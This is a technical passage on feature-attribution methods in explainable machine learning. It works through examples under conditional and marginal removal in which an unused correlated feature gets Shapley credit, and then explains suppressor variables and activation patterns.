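It is debatable whether −1.8x₂ should be called an interaction. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, argue that a method for measuring interactions should split an additive function (a sum of single-feature functions) into exactly those functions, each shifted to average zero. In a related case, they also object to an interaction term that varies with only one feature. Conditional removal doesn't meet the requirement, and it produces such a term. But the term is needed for the parts to add up correctly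 once x₂ has received credit for what it reveals about x₁.

Under marginal or baseline removal, an additive model has no joint parts, so a gap between pure and full effects shows that the model contains an interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues use the comparison this way in their experiments. Under conditional removal, correlation alone can produce the gap, so we can't infer anything definite about the model's formula from it.

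### A decomposition that keeps additive models additive

Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA, proposed in 2007, takes dependence into account, as conditional removal does. But it defines the parts by conditions they must satisfy together instead of computing them one by one from restricted predictions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it as a least-squares problem in which the parts should reproduce F as closely as possible, weighted by the distribution of the data, and must meet a condition called hierarchical orthogonality.

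Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages zero over the data. Hierarchical orthogonality requires the part for a set S to be orthogonal to every function of fewer features from S. The part for x₁ and x₂ must therefore contain nothing that a function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone could capture. Parts for sets that aren't nested, such as {x₁} and {x₂}, may still be correlated. Rahman (2014), in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, notes that all the parts except the constant still average zero.

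The joint part −1.8x₂ breaks this condition because it is a function of x₂, and its product with x₂ averages −1.8. Ferrere and colleagues write that when features are dependent, the usual formula based on conditional averages "does not isolate pure interaction effects".

For an additive model, we can write down a solution to Hooker's problem. The constant is the average output, each feature's part is its own function minus that function's average, and the joint parts are all zero. These parts add up to F. The single-feature parts average zero, and the joint parts meet the orthogonality condition because they are zero. If the problem has only one solution, it must be this one. In a linear model, feature i then gets β_i(x_i − μ_i), however correlated the features are. For F(x) = 2x₁ at (1, 1), the parts are 2, 0 and 0.

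The argument therefore depends on uniqueness. Ferrere and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees it for features with a bounded range and a joint density that stays above some positive minimum. Gaussian features meet neither condition. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (Il Idrissi et al., 2023) proves uniqueness under two other assumptions, that the features have no perfect functional dependence and no degenerate statistical dependence.

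For two Gaussian features, a short argument is enough. Suppose that the same function had two different decompositions. Subtracting one from the other gives

h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + h₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0,

where h₁₂ is orthogonal to every function of x₁ alone and of x₂ alone. But h₁₂ equals −h₁ − h₂, so it is orthogonal to itself and must be zero. That leaves h₁(x₁) = −h₂(x₂). Unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, x₁ can vary while x₂ stays the same, so both functions must be constant. Since they average zero, they are zero.

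Iwasawa and Matsumori nevertheless state that the generalized functional ANOVA does not guarantee that additive functions stay additive. They cite Apley and Zhu for this, without deriving the result or defining Hooker's method in detail. Their worked counterexample, in which x₁ + x₂ has 2x₁ as its first part, uses the conditional-average formula. Their statement can't be right wherever the decomposition is unique. It could hold where the decomposition isn't unique. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data can't distinguish x₁ + x₂ from 2x₁.

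Uniqueness can also fail in ordinary tables of categories, where some combinations never occur. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give an explicit formula for categorical features that still works in this case, but the result may be one of several valid decompositions. They prefer decompositions with mostly single-feature and pairwise parts. They also divide each joint part equally among its features, as the Shapley value does, which gives a version of SHAP based on Hooker's parts. Wherever the decomposition is unique, that version gives no credit to a feature that a linear model doesn't use.

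The generalized decomposition still takes correlation into account. For the product x₁x₂ of two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the orthogonality condition gives each feature its own term, ρ ÷ (1 + ρ²) times (x_i² − 1). The factor ρ ÷ (1 + ρ²) is about 0.5 at ρ = 0.9 and zero when the features are independent. When x₁ and x₂ move together, their product behaves partly like a square, so a function of one feature can capture some of it.

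### Where familiar methods fit

Many well-known methods compute one of the three effects under one of the three removal rules. Baseline, interventional and observational SHAP are all Shapley values, so they differ only in the removal rule.

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their background values. An M plot, short for marginal plot, shows the average output among inputs with a given value of the feature. Despite its name, it uses conditional removal. Subtracting the average prediction from either curve's height at x_i gives a pure effect.

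An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others keep the values of the explained instance. Under baseline removal, the feature's full effect is the prediction minus the curve's height at a reference value. PredDiff, often used on images, subtracts the average output given all the other features from the prediction.

| Method | Removal rule | Effect | Can an unused feature get credit? |
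|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | Baseline | Partial | No |
| Interventional SHAP | Marginal | Partial | No |
| Observational SHAP | Conditional | Partial | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot (centred) | Marginal | Pure | No |
| M plot (centred) | Conditional | Pure | Yes |
| ICE curve (centred) | Baseline | Full | No |
| PredDiff | Conditional | Full | No |

The classification comes from Fumagalli and colleagues, and the last column follows from the definitions. PredDiff and observational SHAP use the same removal rule but treat unused features differently, so the removal rule alone isn't enough to interpret a credit.

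Some methods, such as TreeSHAP, are harder to classify. Fumagalli and colleagues list it as a partial effect under conditional removal, but Filom and colleagues show that its path-dependent variant estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal version, even with very large data sets. Because this variant relies on the structure of the fitted trees, it can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

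Apley introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid the faults of both partial dependence and M plots. The classification lists them as pure effects under conditional removal. But ALE plots average the model's slope in one feature, not its output, over inputs with similar values of that feature, and then add up these averages along the feature's range. In a linear model, the slope is β_i everywhere, so the centred ALE curve is β_i(x_i − μ_i). The curve is flat for a feature the model doesn't use, however strongly that feature is correlated with the others.

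## The unused feature worked through: correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9

Fumagalli and colleagues ran the four-feature experiment at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. At each correlation, they fitted the linear model and explained its prediction for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), combining each of the three removal rules with pure, partial and full effects. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and averaged the results. They used the true conditional distribution, so x₄ doesn't get credit because of errors in estimating that distribution.

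Under baseline and marginal removal, all three effects are 2 for each used feature and 0 for x₄. Only the conditional effects change with the correlation. The paper shows them in bar charts without printed values, so the exact values below come from the formula 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, which the fitted model closely matches. With 10,000 samples and a random error of variance 0.01, a fitted coefficient is typically off by about 0.003, even at a correlation of 0.9.

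### What the known features predict

For a linear model, the conditional restricted prediction needs only the average of each unknown feature given the known ones. Suppose that s features are known and that every pair of features has correlation ρ. By symmetry, the best guess about an unknown feature X_j is the sum of the known features times some number a. The error of this guess must be uncorrelated with each known feature, because otherwise we could improve the guess. The covariance of X_j with a known feature is ρ. The covariance of the sum with that feature is 1 + (s − 1)ρ, since the feature has variance 1 and covariance ρ with each of the other s − 1. Therefore

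ρ = a × (1 + (s − 1)ρ).

If all s known features equal 1, their sum is s, and the average of each unknown feature is

g_s = sρ ÷ (1 + (s − 1)ρ).

| Features known to equal 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| Three | 0 | 0.75 | 0.964 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the first known feature provides most of the information, and a second and third add little. The formula also treats used and unused features alike, because the coefficients don't affect the correlations in the data.

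To get the restricted prediction, start from the full prediction of 6. Each used feature that is still unknown has the average g_s instead of its actual value 1, which lowers the output by 2(1 − g_s). If k used features are unknown, then

F_S = 6 − 2k(1 − g_s).

With nothing known, k is 3 and g₀ is 0, so the restricted prediction is 0, as it should be.

### The three effects

The pure effects follow from this. When only x₁ is known, two used features are unknown, so the restricted prediction is 6 − 4(1 − ρ) = 2 + 4ρ. When only x₄ is known, all three used features are unknown, so the restricted prediction is 6 − 6(1 − ρ) = 6ρ.

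The full effect of x₁ is the change in the restricted prediction when x₁ is added to the other three features. Before x₁ is added, the prediction is 6 − 2(1 − g₃), so the full effect is 2(1 − g₃), which equals 2(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + 2ρ). The full effect of x₄ is zero because x₁, x₂ and x₃ already determine the output of 6.

The partial effects take more steps. These are the restricted predictions at a correlation of 0.9 with and without x₄:

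| Used features known | x₄ unknown | x₄ known | Change due to x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| One | 5.6 | 5.789 | 0.189 |
| Two | 5.895 | 5.929 | 0.034 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Over all orders, x₄ is equally likely to become known first, second, third or last, so its partial effect is the plain average of the last column, 1.406. The four partial effects must add up to 6 and the three used features are interchangeable, so each used feature gets (6 − 1.406) ÷ 3 = 1.531. At a correlation of 0.5, the changes due to x₄ are 3, 0.667, 0.167 and 0. They average 0.958, which leaves 1.681 for each used feature.

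| Effect | Feature | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Used | 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Pure | Unused | 0 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Partial | Used | 2 | 1.681 | 1.531 |
| Partial | Unused | 0 | 0.958 | 1.406 |
| Full | Used | 2 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Full | Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fumagalli and colleagues describe the full effects at 0.9 as "almost zero" for all features, since the other three features already account for the one that comes last. This correctly explains the 0.071 for a used feature, but not the zero for x₄, which is exact at every correlation because the model ignores x₄.

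### Why the unused feature scores 5.4

If we know only that x₄ is 1, the best guess for each used feature is 0.9. The model doubles each one and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 × 0.9 = 5.4.

The calculation for x₁ is nearly the same. Knowing x₁ also leads us to guess 0.9 for x₂ and x₃, which contributes 3.6. Its own term contributes 2, for a total of 5.6. This is 0.2 more than the 5.4 for x₄ because we know x₁ is exactly 1, whereas knowing x₄ only lets us guess 0.9 for x₁, and that difference of 0.1 is multiplied by the coefficient of 2. Most of the credit for x₁ also comes from its correlation with other features, since only 2 of the 5.6 comes from its own term.

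A gap this small is hard to see in a chart. If each restricted prediction is an average of 512 independent draws, the estimated gap between x₁ and x₄ in a single run has a standard error of about 0.11, so one run could easily rank the unused feature higher. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.02.

Because each feature's pure effect includes some of the other features' effects, the pure effects add up to far more than the prediction. At a correlation of 0.9, they total 3 × 5.6 + 5.4 = 22.2, for a prediction of 6. At 0.5, they total 15. The full effects add up to far too little, only 0.21 at 0.9. A pure effect of 5.4 is still meaningful if we read it by itself. It means that x₄ alone takes us nine tenths of the way from the average output to the actual one.

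### What averaging over orders changes

The partial effects always add up to 6, so they can't double count in this way. Yet at a correlation of 0.9, x₄ still gets 92% as much credit as a used feature. Nearly all of this credit comes from the quarter of orders in which x₄ is first, which contribute 5.4 ÷ 4 = 1.35 of its 1.406. The used features also get most of their credit from the orders in which they come first, because the first feature gets most of the 6 and leaves little for the rest.

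Raskutti and colleagues give a related example for measures of prediction error. In their chain, X₁ plus noise gives X₂, X₂ plus noise gives X₃, and X₃ plus noise gives the target. X₁ is useless for prediction once X₂ or X₃ is known, but it has a nonzero Shapley value because it helps when both are missing. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about scoring variables alone, where a variable that is merely correlated with the signal can look important but add nothing once the others are included. In the four-feature model, x₄ has more opportunities to contribute than X₁ does, because it helps whenever any of the three used features is unknown.

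The partial effects also depend on which features we explain. If we leave x₄ out of the explanation, each of the three used features gets 2 of the 6 at every correlation. Including x₄ lowers each of these effects to 1.531 at a correlation of 0.9, although the model and the prediction stay the same.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports this dilution in real data. Its linear model predicts death within five years for 25,535 participants in an American health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The paper calculates conditional Shapley values for these four inputs, then repeats the calculation with body mass index added, although the model doesn't use it. In the second calculation, body mass index gets credit and the other features become relatively less important.

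Dilution grows with each correlated feature we add. Suppose we add six more unused features alongside x₄, for ten features in total, all with the value 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.9. The same calculation gives each used feature 0.65 and each unused feature 0.58, so the seven unused features together get 4.06 of the total credit of 6. Someone who adds up the credit for a group of features could conclude that the prediction depends mainly on features the model doesn't use.

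### As the correlation approaches 1

The partial effects have a compact form. Let h be the sum of the three shortfalls, (1 − g₁) + (1 − g₂) + (1 − g₃). Averaging the changes step by step gives

- unused feature: 1.5 − h/2
- used feature: 1.5 + h/6

Without correlation, each shortfall is 1 and h is 3, so the unused feature has a partial effect of 0 and the other three have 2 each. At a correlation of 0.9, h is 0.188. As ρ approaches 1, h approaches 0 and all four partial effects approach 1.5, an equal split of the 6. At 0.99, the unused feature already has a partial effect of 1.491, and the others have 1.503 each. Every pure effect approaches 6 and every full effect approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1.

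At a correlation of exactly 1, the four features are copies of one another, so the formulas 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and 6x₄ give the same output for every input that can occur. Conditional removal averages only over such inputs, so it gives each feature 1.5 under both formulas. Marginal removal also uses inputs in which the features differ, so it gives 2, 2, 2 and 0 for the first formula and 0, 0, 0 and 6 for the second.

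At a correlation of 0.9, 6x₄ is a clearly worse model than 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. Even the best prediction from x₄ alone leaves about 13% of the variation in the target unexplained, and ten thousand samples are more than enough to establish that x₄ doesn't belong in the formula. So the almost equal credits don't come from doubt about which features the model should use.

### More used features, more borrowed credit

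The pure effect of x₄ includes a contribution from each of the three used features. If there are n used features, each with a coefficient of 2 and the value 1, the pure effect of the unused feature is 2nρ, and that of a used feature is 2 + 2(n − 1)ρ. The difference is 2(1 − ρ) for any n. When nρ is greater than 1, the unused feature's pure effect exceeds 2, the amount that a used feature adds through its own term. This can happen even when the correlation is weak. With fifty used features and a correlation of 0.1, the unused feature has a pure effect of 10.

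These are the effects at a correlation of 0.5:

| Used features | Prediction | Pure, used | Pure, unused | Partial, used | Partial, unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.681 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 1.855 | 1.451 |
| 30 | 60 | 31 | 30 | 1.942 | 1.740 |

The pure effects grow without limit, while the partial effect of the unused feature approaches 2 but never reaches it. So in a wide table with moderate correlations, the Shapley value of an unused feature can come close to that of the used ones. In Chen and colleagues' example, which has one used and one unused feature, the two credits are about equal only when the correlation is very high, but with many used features a correlation of 0.5 is enough.

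### Adding products to the model

The companion model, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, also ignores x₄. Fumagalli and colleagues write that all its features, including the unused one, have "equally high pure effects" at a correlation of 0.9. The exact values are 6.5 for each used feature and 6.37 for x₄.

The linear terms contribute 5.6 and 5.4, as before. The pair product contributes nothing to any pure effect at this input, because its average is 0.9 both when nothing is known and when any single feature is known to be 1.

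The triple product averages 0 before any input is known. If x₁ is known to be 1, the product equals x₂x₃, which averages 0.9, so the pure effect of x₁ is 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5. The same reasoning applies to x₂ and x₃.

If only x₄ is known, all three factors are still random. For three jointly normal variables with the same mean μ and the same pairwise covariance c, the product has mean μ³ + 3μc. Here μ is 0.9 and c is 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09, so the mean is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. The unused feature therefore gets more credit from the triple product than any of the three features in it, and the gap between used and unused features narrows from 0.2 to 0.13.

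The prediction is now 8 and the average output is 0.9, so the partial effects have to add up to 7.1. Working through all 16 restricted predictions at a correlation of 0.9 gives:

| Conditional effect at ρ = 0.9 | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.37 |
| Partial | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| Full | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0 |

With uncorrelated features, the partial effects are 2.83 for x₁ and x₂, 2.33 for x₃ and 0 for x₄, which shows that x₃ takes part in fewer products than x₁ and x₂, and that x₄ is unused. At a correlation of 0.9, someone who saw only the Shapley values would be unlikely to notice either fact. The full effects are 4, 4, 3 and 0 without correlation. At 0.9 they are one twenty-eighth as large but in the same proportions, so they still show both facts.

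### An unused feature that outranks used ones

In the linear model, x₄ never gets quite as much credit as the features the model uses. In a nonlinear model, it can get more. The third model in the experiment is 2x₁ + x₂² + x₃³, which again leaves out x₄. Its prediction is 4 and its average output is 1, so there is a difference of 3 to explain.

When x₄ is known to be 1, x₁ averages 0.9 and its term contributes 1.8. The square of x₂ still averages 1, so it contributes nothing. The remaining term is the cube of x₃, which has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19 given x₄, so the cube averages 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.19 = 1.24. The pure effect of x₄ is 1.8 + 1.24 = 3.04, slightly more than the entire difference.

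Learning x₃ has a smaller effect because it fixes the cube at 1, so the pure effect of x₃ is 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. Learning only x₄ leaves x₃ uncertain, and because a cube rises steeply, the possible high values of x₃ raise the average more than the possible low values lower it.

| Effect at ρ = 0.9 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, conditional | 3.24 | 3.04 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Partial, conditional | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
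| Any effect, marginal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

x₄ has the second-highest conditional Shapley value of the four features, although the model does not use it. An analyst who kept only the top two features would keep x₄ and drop the square and the cube. Fumagalli and colleagues mention only that x₄ "shows again an influence" in this model, which is true but understates the effect on the ranking.

### Other inputs and other correlations

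All these values are for one input, and (1, 1, 1, 1) is a convenient choice. The features agree perfectly, so each is good evidence about the others. It also happens to be the point where learning a feature leaves the average of a square or a pair product unchanged. In the linear model, we can easily work out the credits for other inputs. As *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves, conditional Shapley values for a linear model with Gaussian features are linear in the features' distances from their means, with weights that depend only on the coefficients and the covariances. At a correlation of 0.9, the partial effect of x₄ is

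1.984x₄ − 0.193(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

At (1, 1, 1, 0), the unused feature x₄ is at its mean and its pure effect is zero, but its partial effect is −0.58. Once we know that x₁ is 1, we expect the other features to be near 0.9, and learning that x₄ is 0 lowers that expectation. Such inputs are unusual, since x₄ is 0 or less in only about 1 in 250 cases when the other three features are 1.

These results also depend on the correlations being equal and positive. The pure effect of x₄ at this input is twice the sum of its correlations with x₁, x₂ and x₃. If x₄ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ and none with the other two, its pure effect would be 1.8 instead of 5.4. Correlations of opposite sign can cancel, leaving even a strongly correlated feature with no pure effect. If all the correlations were −0.3, close to the lowest value that four features can share, x₄ would have a pure effect of −1.8 and each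 used feature only 0.8, so the unused feature would have the largest pure effect in absolute size.

The correlations determine these results only because the features are Gaussian. Suppose instead that x₄ is a standard Gaussian variable and x₁ is (x₄² − 1) ÷ √2, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₄ is zero, yet x₄ determines x₁ completely. At x₄ = 2, x₁ is 2.12, and the term 2x₁ alone gives x₄ a credit of 4.24. Zero correlation therefore does not rule out credit for an unused feature.

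## The reverse case: used features whose credit vanishes or changes sign

Borrowed credit is what lifted the unused feature from 0 to 5.4. It can also work against a feature that the model does use. Take

F(x) = 2x₁ − x₂,

where both features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and explain the input (1, 1). Under marginal removal, or with a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1 at every correlation. Under conditional removal, x₂ still gets its own −1 when it comes first, but it also gets 2ρ for what it reveals about x₁. Its pure effect is therefore −1 + 2ρ.

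| Conditional effect | Feature | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | x₁ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Pure | x₂ | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Partial | x₁ | 2 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Partial | x₂ | −1 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Full | x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Full | x₂ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the borrowed term exactly cancels the feature's own term. At 0.9 it outweighs it, so a feature with a negative coefficient gets a positive credit of 0.8. This credit describes the data correctly, since inputs with a high x₂ usually also have a high x₁, and their outputs are above average. But raising x₂ while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output, so reading the 0.8 as the effect of raising x₂ gets the direction wrong.

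The Shapley value also changes sign, but only once the correlation exceeds 2/3. The full effect of x₂ stays negative at this input because x₂ = 1 is higher than its expected value given x₁ = 1.

Even weak correlations can make a used feature's credit vanish or change sign, because small borrowed terms add up just as they do for an unused feature. If a feature with a coefficient of −1 has a correlation of 0.05 with each of ten others whose coefficients are 2, the borrowed terms total 1 and cancel the feature's own coefficient.

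The model may still need a feature that has no pure effect. When ρ is 0.5, x₂ is independent of the output and explains none of its variation alone, while x₁ alone explains 75%. Together they explain all of it, so adding x₂ to x₁ accounts for the remaining 25%.

### Suppressors

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor: it has no statistical association with the target, but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example from brain recording. One channel picks up the signal of interest mixed with a distractor, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the distractor:

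x₁ = signal + distractor, x₂ = distractor.

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. Its two coefficients are equally large, although the second channel contains nothing of the signal.

Suppose that the signal and the distractor are independent standard normal variables and that both channels read 1. The distractor is then 1 and the signal is 0, so the prediction is 0, which is also the average output. The variances are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the covariance is 1. The formulas for linear models give these effects:

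| Effect | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Any effect, marginal | 1 | −1 |
| Pure, conditional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Partial, conditional | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Full, conditional | 0 | −0.5 |

If we know only that x₁ is 1, our best guess is that half of it is signal, so x₁ gets 0.5 when it comes first. If we then learn that the distractor is also 1, we know that the signal is 0, so x₂ gets −0.5. When x₂ comes first, it gets 0 at every input, because we can't infer anything about the signal from the distractor alone. The full effect of x₁ is always x₁ − x₂, so it is 0 in the last row only because x₁ and x₂ are equal here.

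The suppressor shows the opposite pattern to the unused feature x₄, which had a large pure effect and no full effect. For both features, the Shapley value lies between the pure and full effects, so each gets some credit.

The coefficient of −1 describes what happens when x₂ rises while x₁ stays the same, which means the signal has fallen. If the heart beats more strongly, both channels rise together and the output doesn't change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make this point about a similar model and argue that such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". They also suggest how a suppressor might arise in medicine. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to work out whether a reading is unusually high.

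*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a numerical example of this. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25 both in patients with diabetes and in those without.

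After an average breakfast, a reading of 135 implies a 66% chance of diabetes. After a breakfast with an intake of 110, the same reading implies a chance of less than 0.1%, because the food accounts for the reading. The pure effect of breakfast is zero, but its conditional Shapley values are negative for large breakfasts. A careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

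In their second example, the credit for an informative feature changes sign. In a synthetic population, a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, so its pure effect is positive. Two blood sugar measurements rise with both body mass index and diabetes. Once these measurements are known, a high index partly explains high readings, so it lowers the estimated risk. These decreases outweigh the increase from adding the index first, and the Shapley value is negative. The sign changes here between the pure effect and the average over orders, whereas in the model 2x₁ − x₂ at a correlation of 0.9 it changed between the coefficient and the pure effect.

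Martin and Haufe propose a variant of the Shapley value that treats the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. Breakfast then gets no credit and body mass index gets positive credit, but the user has to know, or correctly infer, which variables cause which.

They also define suppressors more broadly than we did above, including informative features whose apparent effect can be distorted in this way, and they note that older definitions partly contradict one another. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the practical extent of the problem as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

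### Activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues wanted to know which brain regions reflect a mental process, which researchers often tried to infer from the weights of a classifier. Their paper distinguishes backward models, which compute the signal from the measurements, as x₁ − x₂ does, from forward models, which describe how the signal shows up in each measurement. The weights of a backward model both amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and we can't tell from a single weight which of these it is doing.

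For linear models, there is a simple way to get from one to the other. If w is the list of coefficients and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the activation pattern is proportional to

a = Σw.

Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. For the two channels,

a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1,

a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The pattern correctly locates the signal in the first channel only.

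Dividing each entry by the variance of its feature gives ½ and 0. By the closed form for linear models, these are the slopes of the two pure conditional effects. The pure conditional effect therefore assigns no credit to the suppressor, but it is also the quantity that assigns 5.4 to an unused feature. Anyone who uses it to avoid crediting suppressors has to accept that it can credit unused features.

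Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also point out that the weights can be zero at most of the channels that contain the signal, or can have the opposite sign to the signal there. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue and also miss the tissue that needed removing.

In another of their examples, the suppressor gets the larger weight. The averages of two classes differ in the first channel and are equal in the second, but noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel, which has no class information, twice the weight of the first. The activation pattern is in the ratio 1 to 0. The second channel is still useful to the classifier, since using both channels raises the correlation between its output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

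They then simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels each, arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left of the grid, and a strong distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, consistently put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between its weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44. Penalties on large weights reduced the problem but didn't solve it, raising the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

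The simulation also shows a limit of activation patterns, because the covariance between each channel and the class did just as well without any classifier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues prove that, for a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. In that case, the pattern describes the data and can be found, up to a scaling factor, without looking at the coefficients.

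The pattern does depend on the model when the fit is imperfect. Suppose the model for the two channels is x₁ − 0.5x₂, which removes only half of the distractor. The covariance of x₂ with the output is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the suppressor gets a positive pure effect despite its negative coefficient. That credit is accurate because half of the distractor is still in the output. Penalties that shrink the coefficients tend to leave part of the distractor in the output.

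If, however, the model's output is exactly the average of the target given all the features, any feature that is independent of the target has a pure conditional effect of zero. This holds for nonlinear models too, because averaging the output over everything except one feature gives the average of the target given that feature.

Neuroimaging researchers still use the method. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the formula Σw to brain-connectivity classifiers before interpreting them.

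### Which methods credit a suppressor?

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how a range of explanation methods treat a suppressor. In their problem, the class is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c.

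The best classifier is linear. With k = cs₁ ÷ s₂, its coefficients are

w₁ = α, w₂ = −αk,

where α = 1 ÷ √(1 + k²) scales them so that their squares add up to 1. Whenever the noises are correlated, the classifier uses the second feature.

| Method | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | α | −αk |
| Permutation importance | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Partial dependence plot | αx₁ | −αkx₂ |
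| Activation pattern | αs₁²(1 − c²) | 0 |
| M plot | αx₁ − αc²h(x₁) | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | αx₁ − ½αc²h(x₁) − ½αkx₂ | ½αc²h(x₁) − ½αkx₂ |

Here h(x₁) = x₁ − tanh(x₁ ÷ s₁²) is the average noise in the first feature given its value. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which for a linear model is that feature's coefficient. The permutation importances are increases in squared error. Marginal Shapley values are the same as the partial dependence plot because the model is linear and both features average zero.

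The entry for x₁ in the activation pattern uses the covariance within each class. Over the whole data set, the covariance of x₁ with the output is larger by α. The suppressor's entry is zero in both cases.

In the last two rows, Wilming and colleagues find M plots suitable for identifying important features and conditional Shapley values unsuitable. Both results are right, even though the two methods use the same conditional distribution, because the results depend on the order in which the features become known. The M plot gives the pure effect, which is zero for x₂. The average of x₁ rises by k for each unit of x₂, which adds αk to the output and cancels the coefficient of −αk. The Shapley value averages this zero with the full effect, so the suppressor x₂ gets half of its full effect, an amount that also depends on x₁.

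One of the paper's settings has noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The coefficients are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the only informative feature. At the input (1, 1), the pure conditional effects are 0.63 and 0, and the conditional Shapley values are 0.31 and −0.32. Averaging over orders roughly halves the suppressor's credit compared with its coefficient, but that credit is still the larger of the two in magnitude, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

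Wilming and colleagues found that several other popular methods also credit the suppressor. One is LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple linear one near the input. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which finds the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. When the noises are correlated in this problem, that change always involves the suppressor, even though changing the suppressor would not affect the true class.

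They count all this as a failure because they require an important feature to be associated with the target. Others dispute that requirement, but the formulas hold whether or not one accepts it.

### Nonlinear models

The pure conditional effect removes a suppressor's credit, but in a nonlinear model it can remove too much. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two independent signals and one distractor:

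x₁ = signal₁ + distractor, x₂ = signal₂ − distractor, x₃ = distractor.

The label is positive if the two signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers the product of the signals, and the sign of that product gives the label. No single feature is associated with the label, because neither signal predicts it without the other. All three pure conditional effects are therefore zero, including those of the two features that contain the signals.

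The paper's method, PatternLocal, looks for a pattern near one input instead of over the whole data set. It has two steps:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, for instance with LIME.
2. Take the training data, give more weight to points near the input, and calculate each feature's covariance with the output of the linear approximation, divided by the variance of that output.

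The second step is the activation pattern again, applied to the approximation. A penalty keeps the result stable when there are few nearby points.

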